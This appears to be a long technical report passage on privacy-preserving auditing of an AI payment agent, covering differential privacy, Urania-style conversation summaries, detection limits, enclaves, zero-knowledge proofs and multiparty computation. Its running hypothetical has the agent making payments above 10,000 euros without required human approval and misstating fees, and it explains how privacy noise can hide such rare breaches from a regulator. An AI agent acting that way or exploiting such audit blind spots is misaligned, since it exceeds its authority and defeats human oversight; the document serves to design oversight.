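The noise has an average size of 1/ε, which is 1 here, and a standard deviation of about 1.4. It is no larger than 3 in 95 per cent of cases, so the bank might publish 4,202. The noise doesn't grow with the count, which makes it negligible for 4,200 sessions but not for three.

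### What delta allows

Some statistics need a δ above zero. Suppose a language model sorts sessions into categories it creates, and only one session falls under "payments to a fertility clinic". Publishing that category's name would reveal the session, however noisy the count. The program therefore publishes a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold τ. A category with a single session exceeds the threshold with probability ½ · e^(−ε(τ − 1)), and δ is the upper limit on that probability. With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the threshold is about 14.

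A δ of one in a million is too large for this bank. A program that published each session in full with that probability would also satisfy the definition, and it would publish an average of one session out of 1,000,000. Lowering δ to one in a billion raises the threshold to about 21.

### Spending the privacy budget

Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy*, describe three properties that follow from the definition. Post-processing means that nothing anyone later does with a published result weakens the guarantee. Composition means that the ε values of separate answers about the same records add up. Group privacy covers people with several records, and the limit for k records together is k times ε.

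Composition matters because averaging repeated answers removes most of the noise. If the bank answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the average would usually be within 0.3 of the true count, and rounding it would then give exactly 4,200. The total ε would be 100. The bank and its regulator should therefore fix a total ε, called the privacy budget, and divide it among the questions. A budget of 1 spread evenly over 40 questions leaves 0.025 for each, so the average error is 40. More careful accounting lets the error grow more slowly with the number of questions, but it requires allowing a small δ.

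Privacy losses from counts for different regions don't add up in this way, because each session belongs to one region. Each session also belongs to one quarter, so a budget that protects sessions resets every quarter. But the same clients come back in later quarters, so their privacy losses do add up. If the bank uses ε = 1 a quarter to protect clients, the total reaches 4 after a year and 20 after five years.

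### Events, sessions, people and client firms

The "one record" in the definition can be anything from a single tool call to everything a client has ever done, and for agent logs the choice of record often matters more than the choice of ε.

| Protected unit | What the noise hides | What it may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Event | one tool call or approval | that a particular session took place |
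| Session | one conversation and its payments | a client's habits over many sessions |
| Person | every session involving one bookkeeper, supplier or employee | a firm that has many bookkeepers |
| Client firm | every session of one client | an employee who approves payments for many clients |

If ε is 1 for each session, a client with 1,000 sessions has a total ε of 1,000, which gives practically no protection. The bank's engineers also decide what counts as a session. If they started a new one for every payment, the same ε would protect less of each conversation. A claim of "ε = 1" therefore means little unless the bank states the unit it applies to, such as a session or a client.

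### Capping each client's contribution

Suppose the bank protects client firms, and one client may account for 1,000 of the region's 4,200 sessions. Removing that client would change the count by 1,000, so the noise must also average 1,000. If a client could have several thousand sessions, the noise would exceed the count.

The usual remedy is a cap. The program counts at most c sessions per client and ignores the rest, which reduces the average noise to c/ε. Suppose the 4,200 sessions come from 200 clients with 6 each, 20 with 50 each, and 2 with 1,000 each. With ε = 1:

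| Cap per client | Sessions counted | Sessions ignored | Average noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,420 | 2,780 | 10 |
| 50 | 2,300 | 1,900 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 4,200 | 0 | 1,000 |

A low cap gives a stable number that is far too small. It also gives the busiest clients less weight, which would mislead the regulator if the agent treated those clients differently. The bank may do better to count the clients for whom the agent asked for approval at least once. That count is 222, and each client can change it by only 1, so the average noise is 1.

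### How Urania summarises conversations

Counts are easy to protect, but Tamkin and colleagues thought a formal guarantee hard to apply to the descriptions that Clio writes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, found a way to do it by keeping the conversations away from the model that writes the final text:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and another program converts the summary into numbers, as in Clio.
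2. A differentially private clustering algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations. The program assigns each conversation to the nearest centre but never publishes the assignments.
3. The program adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those that appear too small.
4. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent.
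5. A model writes the cluster's title and description from those keywords alone.

The last step does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because it is post-processing. The limit of five keywords is a contribution cap. The fixed list can come from public text or from the conversations themselves, though using the conversations increases the total ε.

To test privacy, Liu and colleagues made up 100 conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter. They left that one out of half of 200 runs and used a detector to predict from the summaries whether it was included. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified, non-private version of Clio. This is weak evidence because the detector was crude and, with 200 runs, chance alone can easily move a score by 0.04. The test also used ε = 21, at which differential privacy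 allows a result to be up to 1.3 billion times as likely with the conversation as without it.

The loss of detail is clearer. In tests on a public set of chatbot conversations, Urania covered 72 per cent of the non-private system's topics at its loosest setting and 8 per cent at its strictest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The parts of the budget add up to an ε of about 17 at the loosest setting and 5 at the strictest, so even the latter was not very strict. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the non-private system filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model acting as judge still preferred Urania's summaries in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, but it gave both systems less than 1.4 out of 5 on average.

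A published cluster description may also be based on no data. If noise makes an empty cluster look large enough to publish, Urania gives it random keywords, and the model writes a description from them.

### Later systems and a study of image requests

*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clustering with noisy keyword counts, from which a model proposes topics. With a smaller ε, its topics become broader, whereas Urania's clusters become almost random. On about a million short texts, it cost about $175 to run, compared with $40 for Urania. If no keyword passes the threshold, the model proposes topics from general knowledge, which could look plausible to an auditor even though they contain nothing from the log. Both systems protect single conversations. Cohen and colleagues leave open how well theirs would work if it protected people, and how to keep updating it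 without exhausting the privacy budget.

*SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares systems by having an AI agent answer factual questions from their published output. On real chatbot conversations with ε = 10, the agent answered 7 per cent correctly using Urania, 45 per cent using noisy counts by category, and 59 per cent using SHIP. SHIP publishes an artificial table whose statistics resemble those of the real data, and its designers knew the kinds of question in advance. It did badly on questions about how conversations moved from topic to topic, recovering short paths but losing long ones, because each complete long path is rare. Agent records are also long sequences, so to check whether approval came before payment, the bank should test the order inside each session and publish only the number of sessions that passed.

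*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, November 2026) used Urania to study requests to Google's image generator. The study sorted 2.1 million conversations from the first quarter of 2026 into roughly 800 clusters and measured 21 features, such as whether the user asked to change the lighting. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations about social media trends involved people in the image.

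The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation. Random sampling probably explains much of this low figure. If each conversation has a 1 in 50 chance of being included and nobody knows which ones are in the sample, an analysis with ε = 1 has an effective ε of about 0.034. An audit of every session would not get this reduction. Because the limit is per conversation, it rises to 4 for someone with 100 conversations. No person read the prompts or images, so Tucker-Ray and colleagues could not check the model's labels, and they treat their results as showing only rough patterns.

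### Google's private insights system

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a Google system that combines enclaves with differential privacy. The system analyses transcripts from Recorder, a voice-recording app on Pixel phones, when users have agreed to help improve the app. The phone encrypts each transcript so that only approved programs in enclaves can read it. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model running in an enclave on AMD processors, assigns the transcript to a topic such as "reminder" or "business meeting". Another program counts the topics, adds noise and releases only the resulting histogram. The published example used ε = 1.

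Google's developers can change the model's instructions freely. Even if they told the model to look for a particular user, that user's transcript could change the counts by no more than the cap, and the noise would hide the change.

Lagzdin and Ramage call this protection "user-level", but *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) says the protected unit is a single upload from a device. The two are equivalent only if each user uploads once.

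The system can also set contribution caps automatically. It uses a random part of the data to estimate the 83rd percentile of users' contributions, and the rest to compute the histogram. The estimate needs noise because an attacker could otherwise add 99 invented uploads to one person's real one, choosing them so that the cap would reveal which groups that person belonged to. For the bank's 222 clients, this rule would probably set the cap at 6 and count only 1,332 of the 4,200 sessions. The rule suits data in which no small group of users dominates.

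In the June 2026 talk *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon says the production system processes batches of up to roughly 100,000 inputs without graphics processors. It still has difficulty with models above 20 billion parameters. The bank's agent sessions for the quarter would take about ten such batches, though they may be longer than voice notes.

### Errors and secrets that the noise does not address

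Differential privacy limits what a statistic reveals about one record, but it doesn't make the statistic correct. If the bank leaves unapproved payments out of its log, a noisy count from that log is still differentially private. Labelling errors can also be far larger than the noise. For example, the Rule C judge would add about 10,000 false alarms to a count, compared with noise of one or two.

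The noise also doesn't hide business secrets that show up across many records. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) describes a private analysis as one that still reveals useful information about the population. Suppose the agent asks extra security questions about every payment above 7,000 euros. A noisy chart of those questions by payment amount would show a jump at 7,000, and a thief would learn to stay below it. Thousands of sessions produce that jump, so hiding one client's sessions barely changes it. To keep the threshold secret, the bank would have to withhold the chart or group the amounts into much wider ranges.

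### Proving that the noise is honest

Noise gives a dishonest bank two new ways to cheat. The bank could redraw the noise until the result looked good, or invent a number and claim that noise produced it. This matters most where a high cap makes the noise large.

An enclave can prevent this if its attestation covers the three things Cheu and colleagues list: the program handles each protected unit separately; it caps contributions, adds them up and applies the noise; and it keeps a correct record of the budget spent. In Google's system, each upload carries a policy that fixes ε, δ, the algorithm and the number of times anyone may use the data. An operator might still try to restart the system to erase its record of the budget spent, then average many fresh answers. Google therefore keeps the budget record in the same protected memory as the decryption keys, so wiping one destroys the other.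 Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a later design that adds cryptographic aggregation, so that privacy depends less on the hardware.

A zero-knowledge proof can replace the enclave if the bank and the auditor choose the noise together:

1. The bank picks a secret random number from 0 to 999, say 618, and publishes a salted commitment to it alongside the root of its log.
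2. The auditor sends its own random number, say 290.
3. The bank adds the two, subtracting 1,000 if the sum reaches 1,000, and gets 908. An agreed table converts 908 into noise of +2.
4. The bank publishes 4,202 and proves that this is the count from the committed log plus the noise from the two numbers.

The bank can't control the noise because it commits to 618 before it sees 290, and since the auditor never learns 618, it can't subtract the noise from the result. A real system would use much longer numbers so that the table could include rare, large values of noise. The bank must keep its number secret permanently. As with an enclave, it also needs a deadline so that it can't withhold a result it dislikes.

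## Why privacy noise hides rare violations

Suppose the payment agent made one payment of 14,200 euros last quarter without the human approval that Rule A requires above 10,000 euros. The regulator needs to know about this breach, but it affects only one session, and differential privacy adds noise so that no single session visibly changes a published result. The noise that keeps a curious supplier from learning about that session also keeps the regulator from learning about the breach.

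### The most that any test can detect

*The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) treats privacy as a limit on how well someone who sees a published result can tell which of two logs produced it. The same limit applies to an attacker trying to learn whether a certain person is in the data and to a regulator trying to learn whether it contains a breach.

Let D be the log with the unapproved payment, and D′ the same log without that session. The regulator raises an alarm when the published result looks suspicious, for example when the noisy count of unapproved payments exceeds 4. With δ = 0, the definition of differential privacy gives

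Pr[alarm on D] ≤ e^ε · Pr[alarm on D′]

D′ contains no breach, so an alarm on it is a false alarm. If k sessions contain breaches, the regulator can imagine removing them one at a time, and each removal adds another factor of e^ε:

chance of a true alarm ≤ e^(kε) · false-alarm rate

With ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the regulator has at most a 2.7 per cent chance of detecting one breaching session. The limit is 20 per cent for three sessions and 55 per cent for four. For five, the formula gives 148 per cent, so it no longer limits the chance of detection.

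A companion bound covers missed alarms:

chance of a missed alarm ≥ e^(−kε) · (1 − false-alarm rate)

For five breaching sessions, this bound alone means the regulator must miss the breaches at least 0.7 per cent of the time, which would allow up to 99.3 per cent detection. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, show how to get a tighter limit by applying both bounds one session at a time. With four breaching sessions, the regulator misses them at least 45.4 per cent of the time. A fifth session can reduce that by at most a factor of e, to 16.7 per cent, so the regulator can detect the breaches at most about 83 per cent of the time.

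| Sessions with a breach | Highest possible chance of detection | Chance with an ordinary noisy count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| 4 | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The last column assumes Laplace noise and an alarm threshold of 3.9, which gives 1 per cent false alarms. A better statistical test would therefore gain the regulator almost nothing. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) explains that the limit on such tests is equivalent to the definition of differential privacy, so it also applies to any other kind of noise that meets the definition.

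An alarm is also weak evidence of a single breach. If one bank in 20 has exactly one breach and the others have none, an alarm raises the probability that a given bank has a breach from 5 per cent to at most 12.5 per cent.

If the regulator accepted a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, the maximum chance of detecting a single breach would rise to 27 per cent, but one compliant bank in ten would come under suspicion. Alternatively, the bank could raise ε to 5. The noisy count would then detect a single breach 83 per cent of the time with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, but privacy protection would be weaker for every session, including the compliant ones. Someone who was initially 50 per cent sure that a particular session was in the log could become 99.3 per cent sure.

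### Clients, weekly reports and noise added at source

The number k is a count of protected units. If the bank protects sessions, the conflict matters only when there are a handful of breaches, because noise of one or two hardly affects a count of 1,000. If the bank protects clients, k is the number of affected clients. A thousand unapproved payments from one client's account then count as one unit, and the regulator again has only a 2.7 per cent chance of detecting them, even though the case could be very serious, such as a thief emptying the account. If the bank protects employees, a thousand approvals forged in employee 17's name also count as one unit.

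Frequent reporting makes detection harder. Suppose the bank publishes a count of affected clients every week for 50 weeks and promises each client a total ε of 1. A client who comes back every week appears in every report, so the total must be split across all 50. Each report gets an ε of 0.02, and the noise added to each count has an average size of 50. Kairouz and colleagues note that when δ = 0, better accounting cannot avoid this split.

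If each weekly report has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, a violation would have to affect about 196 clients in one week to have an even chance of triggering an alarm. Over 50 reports, a compliant bank would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance to 1 per cent raises the number of clients to about 391. With a single report covering all 50 weeks and ε = 1, four affected clients would be enough for an even chance of an alarm, at a 1 per cent chance of a false one.

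The bank could also add noise to each record before it leaves the device that created it. Each device would send a 1 for a breach and a 0 otherwise, but flip the digit with probability p. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives the privacy level of this method as ε = ln((1 − p)/p). At ε = 1, the devices would flip about 27 per cent of the digits, so about 269,000 of 1,000,000 compliant sessions would appear as breaches. The auditor can subtract the expected number of false reports, but chance variation still leaves a typical error of about 960 sessions, compared with 1.4 when the bank adds noise once to the total. The log would need about 2,200 breaches, instead of four, for an even chance of detection.

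That loss of accuracy makes sense when people don't trust whoever collects the data. But the bank already holds these records, so adding noise to each one would protect them only from later recipients. Gaikwad uses the flips only for common values and publishes no separate counts for rare ones, which the simulation defined as those below 1 per cent. This design is meant to stop people from extracting a language model's knowledge, but in an audit it would hide the count of unapproved payments.

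### Reading sessions at random

Random inspection adds no noise, but it can easily miss rare breaches. Suppose three of the 1,000,000 sessions contain a breach and the auditor reads 10,000 chosen at random. The auditor has a 99 per cent chance of missing each breach, and a chance of 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, of missing all three. The auditor therefore finds at least one about 3 per cent of the time, while the noisy count detects three breaches 20 per cent of the time without showing anyone a session. To be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one, the auditor would have to read about 632,000 sessions, which would take about 53,000 hours at five minutes each.

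An auditor who finds a breach this way has the session itself as evidence. If the sample contains no breaches, the rule of three shows what the auditor can conclude. When a share p of all sessions contain a breach, the chance that n randomly chosen sessions contain none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a share p of sessions contains a breach, the chance that a random sample of n sessions contains none falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3. An auditor who finds no breaches can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the share is below about 3/n. For a sample of 10,000 sessions, that limit is 0.03 per cent, which allows up to 300 breaches in a full log of one million sessions. The calculation assumes that the bank had no influence over the sample and that the person reading it recognises every breach. If the reader misses half of them, the full log could contain up to 600.

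Samples of paper ballots can be more conclusive because changing the winner of an election usually takes many wrong ballots, whereas one unapproved payment breaks Rule A.

### Threshold alarms

A regulator who wants to hear only when something is wrong doesn't need a figure every week. The sparse vector technique, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2009, reports only whether each count is above a threshold. Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer (2020), in *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited*, set out the basic version:

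1. At the start, the program adds Laplace noise with an average size of 2/ε to the threshold and keeps the result secret.
2. Each week, it adds fresh noise with an average size of 4/ε to the count.
3. If the noisy count is below the noisy threshold, it reports "below" and continues. Otherwise, it reports "above" and stops.

The program can report "below" any number of times without using more of the privacy budget. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) explains why. Adding one client raises each week's count by at most 1, and raising the threshold by 1 offsets this in every week. The noise on the threshold therefore hides the client's effect on the whole series.

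With a total ε of 1 and a 1 per cent chance of any false alarm in 50 weeks, the program has an even chance of raising the alarm when about 32 clients are affected in one week. With separate noisy reports, 391 clients would have to be affected for the same chance. But the program's output is still differentially private, so the detection limit applies and a single affected client is almost undetectable.

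If monitoring has no end date, false alarms would eventually accumulate under a fixed threshold. *Edit-Neighboring Data Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) gives a version that raises the threshold by 8·ln(t)/ε at check t. With ε = 1 and weekly checks, that adds about 31 by week 50.

Alarms use up the privacy budget. In Lyu and colleagues' version, the noise on each count grows in proportion to the number of alarms the program may raise before it stops. Kaplan and colleagues' alternative keeps running after an alarm but removes the records that contributed to it, either immediately or after a set number of alarms. Under this method, the bank's program would eventually stop monitoring the clients the agent had harmed most often.

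The technique is also easy to get wrong. Lyu and colleagues analysed six versions and found that four did not provide the privacy they promised. Three of these gave no finite guarantee, one because it published the noisy count along with each alarm and two because they allowed unlimited alarms. An engineer at the bank who added the noisy count to make an alarm more informative would make the first mistake.

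### Protecting only ordinary records

Researchers who look for anomalies in medical or financial data face the same conflict. *Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou, 2021) states that existing privacy definitions do not allow outliers to be analysed accurately. According to *DPOAD* (2022), earlier systems for finding anomalies with differential privacy all relaxed its definition in some way.

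*One-sided Differential Privacy* (2017) uses a policy that labels each record as sensitive or non-sensitive and protects only the sensitive ones, including the fact that they are sensitive. The bank's policy could label compliant sessions as sensitive and breaching ones as non-sensitive. A program could then report each breaching session with probability 1 − e^(−ε), which is 63 per cent for ε = 1, and never report a compliant one. It couldn't report every breach, because the absence of a report would then prove that a session was compliant. With three breaches and ε = 1, it would report at least one 95 per cent of the time.

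The drawback is that the affected client loses protection because the bank broke a rule. The definition would even allow the program to publish the session's contents. An audit that used this definition should therefore release only a session number, and only to the regulator.

*How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* (Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya, 2019) proposes "sensitive privacy", in which a record's protection depends on the rest of the database. This suits searching for records that resemble few others, but a breach of Rule A may not look unusual. An unapproved payment of 14,200 euros to a regular supplier can resemble hundreds of approved ones, and a law-abiding client with an unusual business may stand out.

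### Exact answers from a proof or an enclave

A zero-knowledge proof or an enclave can release one exact bit showing whether every payment above 10,000 euros had approval. A single unapproved payment always turns a "yes" into a "no", so the release doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. For Rule A, little privacy is lost if the question covers the whole log, because a "no" doesn't reveal which client was affected. Rule C, which forbids misstating a fee, is less suited to this method because a model judge's false alarms would produce a "no" almost every quarter.

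An exact yes-or-no answer about a small group can expose a person. If a branch has only one business client and the answer for that branch is "no", everyone who sees it learns that this client made a payment above 10,000 euros. A minimum group size doesn't solve the problem, because an auditor could ask about all of a branch's clients, then about all but one, and compare the answers.

Exact answers can reveal more as they accumulate. *Sharing privacy-sensitive access to neuroimaging and genetics data* cites a finding by Dinur and Nissim that an attacker may reconstruct an entire database from the answers to many simple queries. An auditor could find a single breach among 1,000,000 sessions with 20 yes-or-no answers, each halving the group left to search. The bank should therefore give exact answers only to questions that cover the whole log, and add noise to any breakdown by branch or client.

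### Inspecting flagged sessions

A regulator who learns that an agent failed a compliance check will want to know what happened. In a two-stage audit, a program first checks the whole log without showing it to anyone, and an authorised inspector then opens only the sessions the program flags.

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) studies a related method for finding terrorists or infected people in a social network. The population consists of targets and protected people, whom investigators can tell apart only by examining them. The search starts with a known target and examines that person's contacts, then the contacts of any further targets it finds. When it runs out of contacts to examine, it scores everyone else by their closeness to the known targets, adds noise to the scores, and examines the people with the highest scores first. The noise ensures that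 the final list of targets reveals little about any protected person's contacts. The privacy loss depends on the number of separate groups of targets the search finds, not on the number of people examined.

Kearns and colleagues tested the method on a network of 235,710 film actors with simulated targets. When most targets belonged to one large group, it found almost as many as a search without noise. When the targets were scattered in small groups, most of the people examined in both searches were protected. At the bank, such a search might find a series of unapproved payments to one supplier, but it would be poor at finding isolated failures.

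The method also gives weaker privacy than an audit needs. It doesn't protect the targets or hide who they are, and its guarantee covers only what the final list reveals, not what investigators see along the way. A search that examined everyone, which at the bank would mean reading the whole log, would satisfy the definition perfectly. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge this but reject such a search as too costly and hard to defend.

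If the first stage of the bank's audit uses noise, a single breach leads to an inspection at most 2.7 per cent of the time, and inspectors also investigate 1 per cent of compliant banks. An exact first stage avoids both problems for rules that a program can check reliably. An enclave can give the inspector the session numbers of any breaches, and the bank can then show the inspector those sessions with inclusion proofs. One inspector, who should be under a legal duty of secrecy, sees the affected client's confidential information, but the client may get the mistake corrected.

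The inspection itself can leak information. If inspectors visit a branch only after an alarm, and the branch has few large clients, its staff and neighbours may guess which client was affected. Regular visits to every branch, whether or not there has been an alarm, would prevent this.

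## Joint computation over records held by separate parties

A proof computed from the bank's own log can't reveal a payment that the log omits, so evidence of the omission has to come from someone else. In the running case, three organisations each hold part of the agent's record. The bank has the approvals and the list of client files the agent opened. The model provider has the prompts and the tool calls the model requested. The payment processor has the record of transfers it actually sent for the bank. Secure multiparty computation lets the three compute a joint result, such as the number of payments missing from the agent's log, even if contracts and confidentiality law stop them from showing each other their records.

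Agents' records are often scattered. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes workflows in which each agent writes to its own database and nothing links one agent's decision to the next. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives whoever runs the coordinating software responsibility for keeping the audit trails coherent. That responsibility does not include the right to read the other parties' logs.

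### Adding numbers that nobody reveals

Suppose the regulator wants the total number of incidents that the three organisations have recorded for the agent. The bank has 12, the provider 30 and the processor 5. With additive secret sharing, each organisation splits its number into three random-looking shares that add up to that number modulo a prime, here 101. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two.

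| | Bank receives | Provider receives | Processor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the bank's 12 | 45 | 88 | 81 |
| Shares of the provider's 30 | 70 | 9 | 52 |
| Shares of the processor's 5 | 23 | 64 | 19 |
| Column total, modulo 101 | 37 | 60 | 51 |

Each party publishes only its column total. The three totals add up to 148, which is 47 modulo 101, the correct answer. The provider and the processor can't work out the bank's 12 from the shares 88 and 81, because any two shares are random numbers. Once they know the answer, however, they can subtract their own 30 and 5 from 47 to get 12, and no protocol that reveals the answer can prevent this.

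Multiplication takes more work. For one payment, let s be 1 if the processor's record shows more than 10,000 euros, and let u be 1 if the bank's record shows no approval. The payment breaks Rule A, which requires human approval, if s·u = 1. The parties start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, none of which anyone knows. They reveal d = s − a and e = u − b, which disclose nothing about s and u because a and b are random. Then

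s·u = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

and each party can compute its share of the right-hand side by itself. Every multiplication uses up one such set of random numbers and requires an exchange of messages, so complicated questions generate a lot of traffic.

### Finding payments missing from the agent's log

Private set intersection lets two parties find the items that their lists have in common, or just count them, without revealing the rest. Exchanging hashed reference numbers would not be safe, because the numbers are easy to guess. One standard method uses secret powers instead. Here it is with remainders after division by 23:

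1. The bank and the processor convert each payment's reference number into another number by an agreed rule. Payment 501 becomes 4.
2. The processor raises 4 to its secret power, 5, and sends the result, 12. The bank raises 12 to its own secret power, 3, and gets 3. It does this for the processor's whole list, shuffles the results and returns them.
3. The bank raises its own 4 to the power 3 and sends the result, 18. The processor raises 18 to the power 5 and also gets 3.
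4. The processor finds 3 in both lists and counts a match.

The order of the two powers makes no difference, so the same payment always gives the same final number. With numbers of realistic size, neither side can undo the other's power.

If the processor sent 38,000 payments above 10,000 euros for the agent and only 37,997 match, three are missing from the agent's log. The shuffling hides which three. If the regulator wants to investigate, the bank can return the list in its original order so that the processor can identify the missing payments. The check covers only payments that went through this processor, and it can't show whether the agent opened another client's file. A regulator with the legal power to see both lists could compare them directly.

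*Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several parties and to any combination of intersection, union and difference. The regulator could ask for payments that the model requested and the processor sent but that are missing from the bank's log. In tests with ten parties holding about a million items each, finding the common items took 8.9 seconds and 738 megabytes of traffic, and counting them took 9.2 seconds. These figures exclude preparation that the parties can do in advance.

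### Parties that cheat

Dong and colleagues assume that every party follows the protocol, although any number of them may pool what they see. Cryptographers call such parties semi-honest. A malicious party may also send false messages to learn more or to change the result. A bank under audit has a motive to do that, so its auditor needs a protocol that also protects against malicious parties.

Baum, Buxbaum and colleagues (2025), in *ORQ*, measured the cost for database queries. In their system, the owners of the data send shares to a few servers run by separate organisations, which do the computing:

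| Servers | What a corrupt server may do | Corrupt servers tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | observe | 1 |
| 3 | observe | 1 |
| 4 | observe and cheat | 1 |

If the honest servers in the four-server version detect cheating, they stop, so a cheating server can block the result but not falsify it. If two servers collude, none of the three versions guarantees privacy.

A join, which matches rows from two tables, used to be especially slow. The servers must carry out the same steps whatever the data, since any shortcut would reveal something about the rows. Comparing every pair in two lists of a million takes a trillion comparisons. ORQ combines the lists and sorts them by reference number, which takes roughly 40 million. This puts entries for the same payment next to each other, and the servers mark any processor entry without a bank entry beside it. They do this on shares, without seeing the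 entries or the marks.

Baum and colleagues tested 31 queries on tables with several million rows in total. With the four-server protocol on a fast local network, the hardest query took 42 minutes, and every query taken from earlier research took less than 10 minutes. Queries took 1.2 to 6.9 times as long on slower connections. The hardest query took 18 hours on those connections with ten times the data. Matching about a million payments requires a single join, so it should take minutes.

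Other researchers later found an attack on the four-server protocol. The repaired version takes about twice as long for some queries but is up to three times faster for others.

If all three organisations trusted the same chip maker and host, they could instead send their encrypted logs to one enclave, which would be faster still.

### Sending the query to the data

In federated analytics, each organisation runs the same approved query on its own records and returns only totals. Government Digital Service's *Using Privacy Enhancing Technologies to Enable International Data Sharing* (2025) describes a UK government pilot of this approach with the US National Cancer Institute on very rare childhood tumours. An enclave decrypted and added the separate totals from English and American patient records, so neither country saw the other's figures. The system then added noise with ε = 1 to each combined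 number and hid any result below 5.

England's disease registry completed its approval process in about two months, while a typical international project takes more than a year. The researchers had not yet produced statistics from real patients when the account appeared in October 2025, so the account is better evidence about approval than about scientific value.

Federated analytics works for questions that can be answered by adding together each party's results, but it can't match individual records. Suppose the bank's log omits three payments and contains three invented ones. The bank and the processor would both report 38,000 payments, so comparing their totals wouldn't reveal the errors.

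Even a total from one site can be sensitive, particularly when each "site" is one person's phone. Secure aggregation hides each contribution and reveals only the sum. Google Research's zero-trust system, announced in May 2026, does this with a single message from each device, whereas earlier versions needed devices to stay online for several rounds. In simplified form, each device adds a secret key to its number and sends the result. The server adds up the messages, and a small committee of other devices helps it remove the sum of the keys, but not any individual key. The system also adds noise before anyone can read the total. All this happens inside an enclave, but a break-in there would not expose anyone's number, because the enclave never holds the numbers separately.

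Google plans to use the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety classifiers work. This use is close to auditing an AI system, but it produces statistics about a model's accuracy rather than checking an agent's actions.

### Prio and two-server aggregation

The most widely deployed form of joint computation handles only simple statistics, such as counts, sums and histograms. It is based on *Prio* (2017), in which a user's device splits each number into shares for two or more servers. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) sets out a two-server version for the IETF, which develops internet standards. It was still a draft, at version 20, in October 2026.

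Prio's first large use was in Covid-19 exposure-notification apps. ISRG, a nonprofit that runs one of the servers, reports processing over 12 billion measurements from them. ISRG's current service, Divvi Up, has handled more than 4.5 billion reports in over three years, some of them from the Firefox browser, according to *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* (Jones and Geoghegan, 2026). *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP* (Geoghegan and Jones, 2026) estimates that running one of the two servers for 100 million reports a week costs about $2,000 a month, which is less than $5 per million reports.

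An auditor could use this to check Rule C, which forbids misstating a fee, with evidence from outside the bank. Each client's accounting software would compare the fee the agent quoted with the fee the bank charged, then send the servers shares of 1 if they differed or shares of 0 if they matched. The total would be the number of misstated fees, and no server would learn which clients were affected. A zero-knowledge proof attached to each report shows that the hidden number is 0 or 1, so a client can't send 5,000, though it could still send a false 1.

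*Prio* suggests that a large company could run the servers jointly with an outside auditor. Clients' reports stay private as long as at least one server is honest, but the total is reliable only if all of them are. A bank that ran one server could hide 500 misstated fees by subtracting 500 from its part of the total. In an audit of the bank, other parties should therefore run both servers.

### The Boston wage-gap studies

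Boston employers have used multiparty computation for about a decade to measure differences in pay without showing anyone their payrolls. The 2025 round covered 125,000 employees at 101 organisations, about 11 per cent of the area's workforce. Women earned 88 cents for every dollar men earned, up from 79 cents in 2023, according to Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

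Massachusetts passed a law in 2024 that requires larger employers to submit payroll data every year, and chose Boston University's platform to collect the data. The university's *From Data to Policy* (2025) names ORQ as the system behind the platform's statistical analysis. Employers benefit from the secrecy because the published figures don't identify any of them. A bank's auditor, by contrast, has to reach a finding about one named organisation, which gives that organisation more reason to falsify its input.

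### Students and taxes in Estonia

In 2015, Estonian statisticians investigated whether computing students were failing to graduate because they had taken jobs. They needed to link education records to tax records, but the tax office could not lawfully hand its records over. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how the agencies holding the records split their data into shares for three servers, run by two government bodies and the software company Cybernetica. The study used 10,495,760 tax records and 623,361 education records, and found that only about 20 per cent of the computing students graduated, but that those studying for a bachelor's degree did not work more than other students.

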